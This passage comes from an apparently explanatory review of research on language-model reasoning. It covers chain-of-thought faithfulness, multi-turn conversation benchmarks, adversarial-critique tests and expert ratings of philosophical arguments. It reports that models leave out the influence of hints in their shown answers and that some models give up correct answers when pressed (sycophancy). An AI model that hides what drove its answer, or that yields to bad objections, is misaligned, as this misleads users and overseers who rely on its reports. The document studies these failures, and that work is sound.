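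These measurements suggest when a chain of thought is likely to affect the answer. If a model can answer a question without one, the text may be a write-up of a conclusion it would have reached anyway. But a long series of dependent steps won't fit into a single pass through the network, so the chain of thought behind a difficult proof almost certainly contributes to the result. Even then, the text may not show a reader how the model found the proof.

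### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati's explanation for the value of written steps is that they help a model to retrieve something approximately right from its training. He told Quanta Magazine that this "approximate retrieval" lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares it to a person mumbling to jog their memory, when almost any related words might help. In Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the group describes written steps as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T, the model learns to produce extra text A such that

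P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

This condition does not require A to be true, relevant, or even made of words. The idea fits the results with the dots and the borrowed mazes well, but it is also compatible with ordinary reasoning, because a correct argument is one kind of text that makes a correct answer more likely. Evidence for retrieval therefore has to come from experiments in which irrelevant text works as well as relevant text, and so far these have mostly involved small models and narrow tasks.

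Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons through the problem as a person would. His best evidence is the unit distance proof, which the model cannot have retrieved whole. A defender of approximate retrieval could reply that the model retrieved fragments of known arguments and combined them. But if retrieval includes choosing fragments from a distant branch of mathematics and fitting them into a new and valid proof, it includes much of what mathematicians do when they reason. The proof is therefore a serious problem for the simplest version of Kambhampati's view, though it does not show that the model's chain of thought faithfully describes how it found the proof.

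With the raw chain of thought and access to the model, outsiders could test this by altering an important step and seeing whether the proof changed. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their leading models, so most of the detailed evidence comes from open models. The researchers Quanta interviewed acknowledged that findings on small open models may not apply to the best ones. A larger model might make better use of its written steps, or need fewer of them.

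What companies do show users may be a poor substitute for the chain of thought. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the rates were 93.0% and 0%. A short answer to a multiple-choice question may leave no room for such details, but someone who read only the answers would not learn that the hint had played any part.

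Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a model's answers without being able to check them. Seeing the full chain of thought, or a summary of it, made people more likely to accept the answers, including the wrong ones. Evaluators should therefore not count how convincing they find a chain of thought as separate evidence that the answer is right.

### Arguments inside a chain of thought

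Some chains of thought read like discussions between several people, which Kim and colleagues (2026) call "societies of thought". The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for conversational features in chains of thought, such as questions followed by answers and disagreements between points of view. Text from reasoning models contained about 2.9 distinct perspectives on average, compared with 1.4 for ordinary models. The conversational features were more common on harder problems.

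The researchers also tested whether the exchanges help. One test used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, as in (75 + 50) × 6 + 100 + 3 = 853. Strengthening a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise made a model's text more conversational and doubled its accuracy at Countdown. In another experiment, the researchers showed small models examples of Countdown solutions before training them further. After 40 steps of that further training, a model that had seen solutions written as dialogue scored 38%, one that had seen them as monologue scored 28%, and one that had seen no examples scored 6%.

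Kambhampati and colleagues object that such analyses are often qualitative and do not directly connect the story in the text to the final result. That criticism is fair for counting perspectives but less so for the other two experiments, in which the researchers changed something and measured the effect on accuracy. But strengthening one internal pattern could improve the model's arithmetic and make its style more conversational without the style causing the improvement. The dialogue examples helped one model learn faster, but with enough training the model that had seen monologues almost caught up. A second model kept its advantage from dialogue.

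If the effect is real, arguing with itself may help a model detect mistakes. This is less demanding than a conversation with a person, because the same model produces both the claims and the objections.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity directly rather than relying on what the model writes. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which translates activity in the middle of a network into the words ranked highest at that point. In chains of thought that never mentioned the Stanford professor, words from the hint still appeared among the top five candidates, often near the word "answer" or near words that mark a change of direction, such as "however". The method can therefore reveal an influence that the text omits, though finding a word inside a network does not prove that it affected the answer.

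Zhao and colleagues took the difference between a model's average internal activity on high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the activity on a step the model had been ignoring. This recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of cases where earlier steps contained errors and the model had ignored its own correct check. Researchers can thus at least partly detect and change, inside the network, whether a model uses a written step.

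Both methods work best when researchers already know what to look for. Explaining everything a network does is much harder. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team has shifted from that goal to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that turn internal activity into readable text have made more progress, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Like a chain of thought, such a translation could be unfaithful. Researchers can test it by changing the internal activity it describes and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should if the translation is accurate.

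## Experiments that place reasoning inside a conversation

In a conversation, the other participant helps decide what comes next, and a model often has to reply before it has all the information. To find out how this affects reasoning, researchers give a model the same task once as a complete question and once as a conversation, and compare the scores.

### One instruction, split over several turns

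Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards", short messages that each add one piece of information. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The answer is five hours, because eight melt every hour and he gains only 12. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, the target of 60 and the melting, one at a time.

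GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had access to all the shards, chose whichever best followed the tested model's last reply, and rephrased it. Whenever the tested model proposed a full solution, the software scored it. The conversation ended when a solution was correct or the shards ran out, so a wrong early answer did not count against the model if a later one was correct.

The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, including arithmetic, writing code and summarising documents. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format. Scores averaged over models and tasks were 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic and from 93.0% to 46.0% on writing database queries.

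Rewording explains little of this drop. When the researchers put all the shards into one message as a list, models kept 95.1% of their score on the original instruction. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages lowered scores. Scores did not drop when models translated a document a few sentences at a time, probably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

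Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts. From the ten scores for each instruction, they calculated:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

On average, aptitude fell by 16% when the instruction was split, while unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers concluded that the models mostly became less reliable and lost little of their ability.

This conclusion depends partly on the measure. Four of the six tasks allow only a score of 0 or 100. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves the problem in only three, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability rises to 100. A fall from ten successes to three would therefore count entirely as lost reliability. High aptitude on these tasks means only that a model sometimes succeeds. Occasional success is still evidence of ability,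 because a model is unlikely to guess a working database query, but a user who has the conversation only once may not get a correct answer.

### Answering too early

Models often proposed a full solution before they had enough information, filled the gaps with guesses, and then relied on their own wrong answers in later turns. Longer replies tended to contain more of these guesses. The performance of the two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped about as much as that of the others, and their replies were 33% longer on average.

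In a further experiment, the user ended the split conversation by repeating all the shards in one message, and the model made a last attempt. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%. The model scored 90.9% when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. Both messages contained the same information, so most of the remaining 14-point gap probably came from the model's earlier replies, which were still in the split conversation.

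In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the drop comes from misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. Nobody told the models that more information was coming. Some users who ask a vague question want an immediate guess, but most people, if asked when Jay would be ready, would first ask what he was doing.

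Training experiments support the view that the ability is there. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, worked with five open models of 3 to 14 billion weights, all of which did at least 31% worse on split arithmetic problems. The researchers first trained each model on conversations in which it put off answering until it had enough information. This made the models too hesitant. In a second stage, each model acted as its own teacher. One copy saw the whole problem in a single message, another saw it over several turns, and training brought the second copy's probabilities for the words of the final answer closer to the first copy's. The researchers measured the share of the loss they had recovered:

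recovery = (split score after training − split score before) ÷ (single-message score before − split score before)

Recovery ranged from 75% to 100%. Since the teacher was the same model, it couldn't have taught any arithmetic the model couldn't already do. The early answers were therefore largely a habit, at least in these small models.

The habit of filling in missing premises can still be a fault in reasoning. If a model assumes that none of the snowballs melt, its conclusion is unsupported even if its arithmetic is correct. A person discussing an unfamiliar concept also needs to notice when a premise is missing. But the drop in Laban and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that models get worse at following an argument as a conversation gets longer.

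### The same question at a travel desk

In the split conversations, a model's own replies could mislead it. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, removed this possibility by writing the earlier turns themselves. Their eight tasks involve questions a traveller might ask, such as the price of several train tickets with different discounts or the shortest walk between some museums. In one format, the model received the question and all the data it needed in a single prompt. In the other, it acted as a travel assistant partway through a conversation, and an earlier search had returned the same data.

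The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 examples of each task. Most scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the plain questions and did substantially worse in the dialogue. In one example, the prompt gave sunset as 19:57, and the model had to find the last train that would arrive before then. The correct answer was the 17:59. In the dialogue, a model recommended the 19:59, stating that it would arrive at 21:27 and that sunset was at 21:20. The model had made up that sunset time, and the train would still have arrived after it.

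Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Combining the traveller's requests into a single message raised scores, and adding a few turns of conversation to the plain questions lowered them. Removing the assistant's search and booking tools often helped. Telling the models to act as a travel assistant made about half of them perform worse, even without a conversation.

On the plain questions, the models usually wrote out a chain of thought. In the dialogue, they tended to give a short answer first and justify it afterwards, even when nobody had asked them to be brief. This may explain why they did worse in the dialogue, since answering first meant they had no written partial results to work from. Some multiplied a price by the discount instead of by what was left after the discount. Telling the models to take more time when a question needed reasoning helped some of them, but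 it didn't make their replies longer, and a large gap between the two settings remained.

Reasoning models can write their steps separately from the reply. Kartáč and colleagues call this an obvious remedy, though too slow and expensive for many live assistants. It would not necessarily help with the split instructions, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had room to reason but lacked a fact. A lower score in conversation can therefore have at least two causes, too little room to reason and missing information, and a single figure for the drop does not distinguish them.

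### Newer models and longer conversations

Most of the models in these two studies are now old. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao et al., 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one conversation, the user complains early on about cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers that are easy to keep at home. A good answer leaves out lilies and anything else poisonous to cats.

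GPT-5.5 did best, but only 41.1% of its responses met every requirement. With partial credit, it scored 77.2%. Some failures had causes other than forgetting. In a pet-safety task, Grok 4.5 recalled the cat and identified lilies as toxic, but recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. After several changes to a price, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported one that the user had already replaced.

These scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary conversations, because Ye and colleagues chose their 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for difficulty. Their main results also don't include the same tasks given in a single message. In a more direct test of the conversation's effect, they removed the model's own earlier replies. Models then kept better track of values that had changed, as one would expect if old replies had been misleading them. But the earlier replies also helped models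 remember minor details such as the cat, so removing them is not a general solution.

Allowing models to reason before answering raised scores by 7.1 to 14.0 points in the five model families where the researchers could switch reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped least on tasks where the right response was to hold back. In one of these tasks, a user sets formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine, then asks for the quarantine plan before any condition has been met.

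*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models as assistants with access to online services. A simulated user made a vague request, answered any questions about it, and then made two follow-up requests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall success rate. It succeeded on 74.7% of first requests, 65.4% of second and 68.6% of third, and completed all three in 39.8% of conversations. Every model did better on the first request than on either follow-up.

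Gholami and colleagues warn that this doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. The follow-ups were different requests, and the model judge had no access to search results from earlier in the conversation, so it may have marked down answers that correctly reused them. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score on real patients' questions fell from 75.2 on the first to 59.0 on the third, but the later questions may have been harder.

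*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing complete and split versions of questions that require several facts. Scores were lower on the split versions, with or without a search system to find the facts, and the models that scored best on complete questions were not always those whose scores changed least. The effect therefore extends beyond the tasks in the original study. Its size in the best current models is less clear, because neither *Hy-MultiTurn* nor *ToolTurns* measures it.

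*ToolTurns* also shows that judging conversations by their general quality can be misleading, because a conversation can read well even when the user never gets what they asked for. A model judge rated each conversation on features such as consistency, relevance and efficiency. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overall rating but the second-lowest success rate, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23 across the nine models.

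### Thesis, antithesis, synthesis

In all these experiments the user cooperates. Abbasloo's method, SIEV, adds an opponent. Its three stages come from a traditional account of Hegel's philosophy, in which a position (the thesis) meets a contrary one (the antithesis) and the conflict leads to a view that takes account of both (the synthesis).

After the model answers a benchmark question, a second copy is told to challenge the answer "no matter what", even if it thinks the answer is correct, and to propose what could be a better one. The first copy then receives the criticism and an instruction to "update your answer" in light of it. The first and last answers are both scored against the key. For GPT-5-chat on school arithmetic, accuracy fell by about 40 points between them.

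Abbasloo also calculates a combined score, which rewards a model for producing real opposition:

score = final accuracy × (0.7 + 0.3 × opposition rate)

The opposition rate is the share of questions on which the second copy proposed a different answer from the first. Adjusting for it is sensible, because a model has an easy test if its second copy usually agrees with the first. But when the first answer is right, any different answer is wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini had the second-highest final accuracy on arithmetic, 91.6%, but its combined score was 72.2% because its second copy proposed a different answer only 29.4% of the time. Its first answers were right 96.1% of the time, so most of that drop came from the second copy not following instructions to argue for a wrong answer.

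A better correction is to divide the loss in accuracy by the opposition rate. If nearly all the losses occurred where the two copies disagreed, this gives the approximate share of disagreements that made the model lose a right answer.

| Model | First answer right | Last answer right | Opposition rate | Loss ÷ opposition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.1% | 93.6% | 95.5% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 96.1% | 91.6% | 29.4% | 15% |
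| GPT-5-chat | 96.4% | 56.2% | 85.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.8% | 84.4% | 15.5% | 67% |

GPT-5-nano looks fairly steady if we count only its final answers, but it seems to have given way in about two thirds of its few disagreements. Abbasloo was right that final accuracy can make a model look better than it is when it faced little opposition. This correction does not penalise a model for declining to argue for a wrong answer.

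The instruction to update is a more serious problem. It doesn't include the option of keeping the original answer, so a model may change a correct answer because the criticism was persuasive, because its confidence was low, or because it was following the instruction. A researcher could separate these explanations by repeating the experiment with a neutral instruction, such as to give a final answer after considering the criticism. If GPT-5-chat then kept its correct answers, most of its 40-point loss would have come from following the original instruction, but if it still lost them, the case for weak reasoning would be stronger. o3's result is easier to interpret than GPT-5-chat's because o3 kept nearly all its correct answers despite the criticism and the instruction.

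GPT-5's final accuracy on arithmetic also depended on which model wrote the objections. It was between 5.4 and 14 points higher when other models wrote them than when a copy of GPT-5 did. A model that is good at arguing for false answers faces more persuasive objections when tested against itself, so its score reflects both its steadiness and its skill at persuasion. Abbasloo concludes more generally that apparent reasoning ability may depend heavily on the form of the input.

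### Giving way and good reasons to revise

A model that never changed its mind would do very well at defending correct answers and would be useless in a discussion. To separate warranted revision from sycophancy, an experiment needs to measure two rates:

h = probability of switching when the first answer is wrong and the objection is right

s = probability of switching when the first answer is right and the objection is wrong

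Neither a model that always gives way (h = s = 1) nor one that never does (h = s = 0) is evaluating the objections. A good reasoner has a high h and a low s, so h − s is more informative than either rate alone.

SIEV's change in accuracy combines the two, and on arithmetic, where nearly all the first answers are right, it depends almost entirely on s. MMLU leaves more room for improvement, and some models gained accuracy in some subjects, but every model lost accuracy on average. In one physics question, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer and kept it after its second copy proposed the right one. It had accepted bad objections to correct answers on other questions, so neither general stubbornness nor general compliance describes its behaviour well.

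It also matters why a model changes its answer. Kartáč and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which asking a model to confirm its answer lowered its accuracy. Such a request adds no new fact or argument, though it might prompt a useful second check. If the model mostly switches from right answers to wrong ones, it is probably responding to the suggestion that it made a mistake. A more complete test would vary the argument and the pressure separately, to check that the model changes its answer when given a politely worded proof but not when a bad argument is repeated for the tenth time.

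Games can test revision without social pressure, because the feedback is reliable. In *TurnBench-MS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models try to find a secret three-digit code by testing guesses against several checkers. Each checker has a hidden rule, such as that two digits must be equal, and returns only pass or fail. The best model found the code in 81.5% of games, while five people new to the game averaged 96%.

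In a harder version, the answer came from a different checker than the one the player had asked, and the player had to work out which. Players therefore had to revise their assumptions about where the evidence came from as well as their guesses about the code. The best model won 8 of 45 games (17.8%), while people averaged 94%. The models, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are too old for these figures to indicate what current ones can do. But the game tests a kind of revision that matters in conceptual discussion, where an objection may show that a question has been measuring the wrong thing.

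### How much help did the model get?

A good answer at the end of a conversation may be partly due to the person who asked the questions. An experiment can measure this by giving the model a task it can't complete alone and recording how much help it needs.

In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues had one model interview another about 55 programming tasks. The interviewer could see a reference solution, the other model's code and any error messages. After each attempt, it gave hints meant to be minimal, until the code met all the requirements or the attempts ran out.

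The scoring takes account of which requirements depend on others. To build a program that detects the mood of tweets, for instance, a model must load the tweets, clean them, turn the words into numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. A requirement counts only if all the ones it depends on are also met:

score = requirements met, with their prerequisites, ÷ all requirements

With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, o4-mini's average rose from 50.6% to 58.9% after hints, the best final result of the five models, although it had not scored highest without them. GPT-4.1-mini's own average fell from 55.0% to 45.6% after hints. The older GPT-3.5 fell from 35.5% to 6.6%, partly because it struggled to reproduce the complete program after each change. Scores varied widely between tasks, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

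The gains are hard to interpret as improved reasoning. If a model can't load the tweets, it fails all five requirements, and a single hint about where to find them could raise its score from 0 to 100%. The clearest improvements were on requirements about data and software set-up. Some hints were also far from minimal, including one that named the exact function, dataset and settings to use, "as shown in the reference solution". Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that specific hints can reveal the answer.

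They compare scores before and after help but don't report how many hints each model used. A count would be useful because a model that needs one hint has done more of the reasoning itself than a model that needs nine. The hints would also have to give similar amounts of help, which is hard to arrange when one hint can supply a missing fact and another the main idea. Laban and colleagues' split instructions avoid this problem by fixing in advance everything the user can reveal.

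Researchers can also divide the credit by replacing one participant partway through. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) had a model ask a simulated user ten questions about films and then recommend one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the questions and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash made the recommendation, the score was 75.2%, 11% below the stronger model alone. When they swapped roles, the score was 75.7%, 13% above the weaker model alone. Asking good questions and using the answers well therefore contributed about equally. A similar swap could show how much a conversation with a person depends on that person. If a much less knowledgeable questioner got equally good ideas from the same model, the model would deserve more of the credit.

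### People in place of simulated users

*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins et al., 2024) is an early study that used real people. Its participants, who ranged from undergraduates to professors of mathematics, proved undergraduate-level theorems with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 as assistants. They worked with the models on CheckMate, a platform built for the study, and rated each reply for correctness and helpfulness.

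The two ratings usually rose and fell together, but not always. An incorrect reply can suggest a useful approach, and a correct one may not help someone stuck on a different step. A test that scores only the final proof would miss both cases. Experienced mathematicians also contributed case studies of longer exchanges with GPT-4. The researchers concluded that a good assistant should communicate its uncertainty, respond well to corrections and give concise reasons. The models are long obsolete, but these qualities are much closer to what a conceptual discussion requires than remembering a shard is.

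However, ratings of helpfulness depend on who is asking, and mathematicians don't have time to hold thousands of conversations. These limits help explain why most later researchers returned to simulated users and questions with known answers. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated conversations are not representative of real ones, and that they studied only tasks with definite solutions. Their simulated user always stated the aim in the first message and had supplied every necessary fact by the last.

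Discussion of a concept rarely has that structure. When a questioner introduces the daughter finishing her father's boat, the case may show that the definition of the sunk cost fallacy needs to change, or that the original question was badly framed. The questioner isn't holding back a correct definition to reveal a piece at a time. A model could get a perfect score on every experiment with an answer key, by waiting for the missing facts and rejecting bad objections, without ever proposing a distinction that the questioner hadn't already made.

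## Expert ratings where no answer key exists

When a model draws a new distinction in a discussion, someone has to judge it, and a judge with a view on the question may reward the side they agree with. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this problem by having experts rate arguments and leave the conclusions open. They later named the dataset LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation).

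### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers disagree about utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, but they agree much more about which objections it has to answer. Cooper and colleagues imagine that Alice proposes the theory and Bob objects. He could say that our moral judgements seem to depend on more than the consequences in trolley cases, where someone can save several people by sacrificing one. Or he could say that the theory has problems when the amounts of good are infinite. Both objections are reasonable if Alice hasn't addressed them, but the infinity objection hardly matters if she has limited her theory to finite cases. The trolley objection is more central, though it will always rely on intuition. A reader can accept these assessments without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

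The researchers infer that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when the judge knows what the other side has already said. They admit this is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence is that both sides of big philosophical debates often recognise the same arguments as important, even though few of these debates have ever ended.

Each item in the dataset pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. The positions come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources, and cover subjects such as decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. The 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, usually spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short item. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with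 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset is that an "ought" can be derived from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible. The argument's premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to the position, both premises are purely descriptive, since the first is about what she believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

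The objection in Critique 1 is that the first premise already contains an "ought". It does contain the word, but only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thought that nobody had any moral obligations could still accept that she believes this. The objection in Critique 3 is to the second premise. The argument works only if that premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

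The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The table shows the scores that Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave both critiques and the scores that Claude Opus 4 gave critique 1.

| Dimension | What it measures | Critique 1, Cooper | Critique 1, Opus 4 | Critique 3, Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
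| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

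Two other experts gave critique 1 overall scores of 0.00 and 0.05, and critique 3 scores of 0.95 and 1.00. Opus 4 wrote in its explanation that the first premise describes a belief. This fact defeats the critique, but Opus 4 did not use it and went on to write that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

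The researchers score a model in two main ways. The first, the weighted pairwise ranking error, considers only whether the model puts two critiques of the same position in the right order. If r₁ and r₃ are an expert's overall ratings of critiques 1 and 3, and the expert prefers critique 3, then:

- loss = 0 if the model also rates critique 3 higher
- loss = (r₃ − r₁)/2 if the model rates them equally
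- loss = r₃ − r₁ if the model rates critique 1 higher

With Cooper's ratings, r₃ − r₁ = 1. The loss then depends on how Opus 4 would rate critique 3. To use invented ratings as examples, 0.95 would give a loss of 0, 0.9 would tie the two critiques and give a loss of 0.5, and 0.8 would give a loss of 1. A model can therefore badly overrate a poor critique and incur no loss, as long as it rates the good one even higher. The researchers average the losses over all pairs of critiques of a position, then over positions. Mistakes about nearly equal critiques add little to the loss. If an expert rated two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, putting them in the wrong order would give a loss of only 0.02.

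The second measure compares the ratings themselves. Writing Δ for the difference between the model's rating and the expert's, and leaving aside critiques too unclear to rate properly, the loss is:

0.5|Δ overall| + 0.2|Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δ clarity| + 0.1|Δ correctness| + 0.05|Δ dead weight| + 0.05|Δ single issue|

For Opus 4 on critique 1, this comes to 0.45 + 0.18 + 0 + 0.10 + 0 + 0 = 0.73, about three times its average of 0.242 across the dataset.

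The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often can't say which of the two a critique lacks. For example, one objection is that "sunk cost" is an accountant's term and so can't apply to the boat the daughter is finishing for her late father. One rater might say the objection attacks the whole charge against her and fails (centrality 1, strength 0). Another might say it is right about where the term comes from but that this doesn't matter (centrality 0, strength 1), so the product is 0 either way.

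Even the Aunt Dahlia case doesn't completely separate arguments from conclusions. A defender of the position could reply that the second premise is about one person's reliability and mentions no obligation. By giving critique 3 nearly full marks, the raters made a philosophical judgement about what counts as a moral claim, though most readers will probably agree with it.

### How far the experts agree

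Oesterheld's ratings of 209 critiques had an average loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings of them, using the second measure. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a loss of 0.208 on the same critiques. Two other experts' ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were.

In a more careful test, four people independently rated 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were not supposed to change a rating just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, individual raters' ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and afterwards by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.169. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because each person's own ratings were part of the average.

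Large disagreements most often arose because raters read the text differently or had different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. Raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true could still largely agree on how strong the critique was, which is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset. Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to say that a person whose government removes their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but a person born without legs is not. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling they found this comparison.

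Raters also disagreed about what a position already takes into account. One position was that the state should move households to mix ethnic groups evenly across districts, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ran from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it limits people's choices, so one rater may feel that the critique adds nothing, while another may feel that the proposal needed to answer it.

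The larger problem is that so few people did the rating. Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings in the 2025 version, and four of the six raters co-wrote the paper. In the later version she rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. With 2,140 ratings in total, at most 679 critiques can have a second rater, so more than half of the dataset rests on one person's judgement. The researchers accept that different raters might have given different results.

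The researchers suspect that a model could also score well as a judge just by noticing cues such as a critique's source or length. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. The researchers hid the source of each critique from the raters, except in some early ratings, but say that it is often obvious when a model wrote one.

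### Better models and more thinking

The 2025 paper ranked about 40 models by how well they ordered critiques. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, did no better than random. Newer and larger models generally did better, but the result could have been different. If developers had trained their best models hardest to please people, those models might have been the most reluctant to call an argument bad.

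Extra thinking made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 with thinking mode on, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes were within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers had trained this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skill didn't carry over to this task.

A later study of the same kind of rating, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, compared models' ratings with and without written reasoning. Reasoning before rating reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error by 23%, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. It reduced the error of Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, by only 8%, from 0.1082 to 0.0997.

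The two studies compared different things, so the difference in their results doesn't show that thinking has started to help. The 2025 prompt told every model to think step by step, so models with the thinking mode off still wrote out some reasoning before giving a rating. The later study compared thinking with no written reasoning at all. Both results could be true of the same model if a page of reasoning helps and ten more pages don't. The 2025 study also tested models that are now obsolete, so its result is weak evidence about whether current models benefit from long reasoning on such questions.

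### Testing for contradictions

Experts are slow, and they may share each other's mistakes. An alternative is to check a model's answers for contradictions, which a program can often do without knowing the right answer. ACCoRD, the team's second test, does this by collecting probabilities or preferences on conceptual questions from separate copies of a model and checking whether they are consistent.

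ACCoRD has 18 types of rule. One is that P(A) ≥ P(A and B), because A is true whenever A and B are both true. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 that insects are conscious. In another conversation, it gives a probability of 0.40 that insects are conscious and that farming them is wrong. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing anything about insects. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints, and the researchers use only the 567 that they checked and approved themselves.

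Other researchers have applied the same idea to questions that do have answers, so they can check whether contradictions go with mistakes. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Suppose a model gives a firm a 50% chance of getting new funding, an 80% chance of finishing its production line with the funding and a 20% chance without it. The overall chance of finishing must then be 50%, so a direct estimate of 70% would be inconsistent. Among seven leading models, coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent incoherence was a sign of inaccuracy and was unrelated to how long a model reasoned.

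*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the incoherence of models' forecasts as an amount of money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, a trader can sell them a one-dollar bet on each outcome, for 60 cents and 50 cents. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the trader gains 10 cents whatever happens. The researchers asked models for probabilities of future stock returns and recorded the largest profit a trader could guarantee. Models differed more in coherence than in accuracy, and the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

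Both studies suggest that coherence is worth measuring. Neither shows that it goes with good judgement in philosophy, where the evidence is much thinner. Oesterheld made 398 slightly reworded versions of LMCA critiques and checked how much each model's ratings changed. For a critique and its rewording, the measure was based on:

(average rating of the original − average rating of the rewording)² ÷ variance of the model's ratings across the dataset

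Without the division, a judge that rated everything 0.3 would count as perfectly consistent. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and error on LMCA was 0.38 when Oesterheld excluded one extreme case and 0.19 when he included it. He also tested GPT-5 Nano with 116 combinations of prompt and settings. Combinations that made it more consistent also tended to make it a better judge, but the correlation was weak (0.24). In a similar experiment with Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was close to zero.

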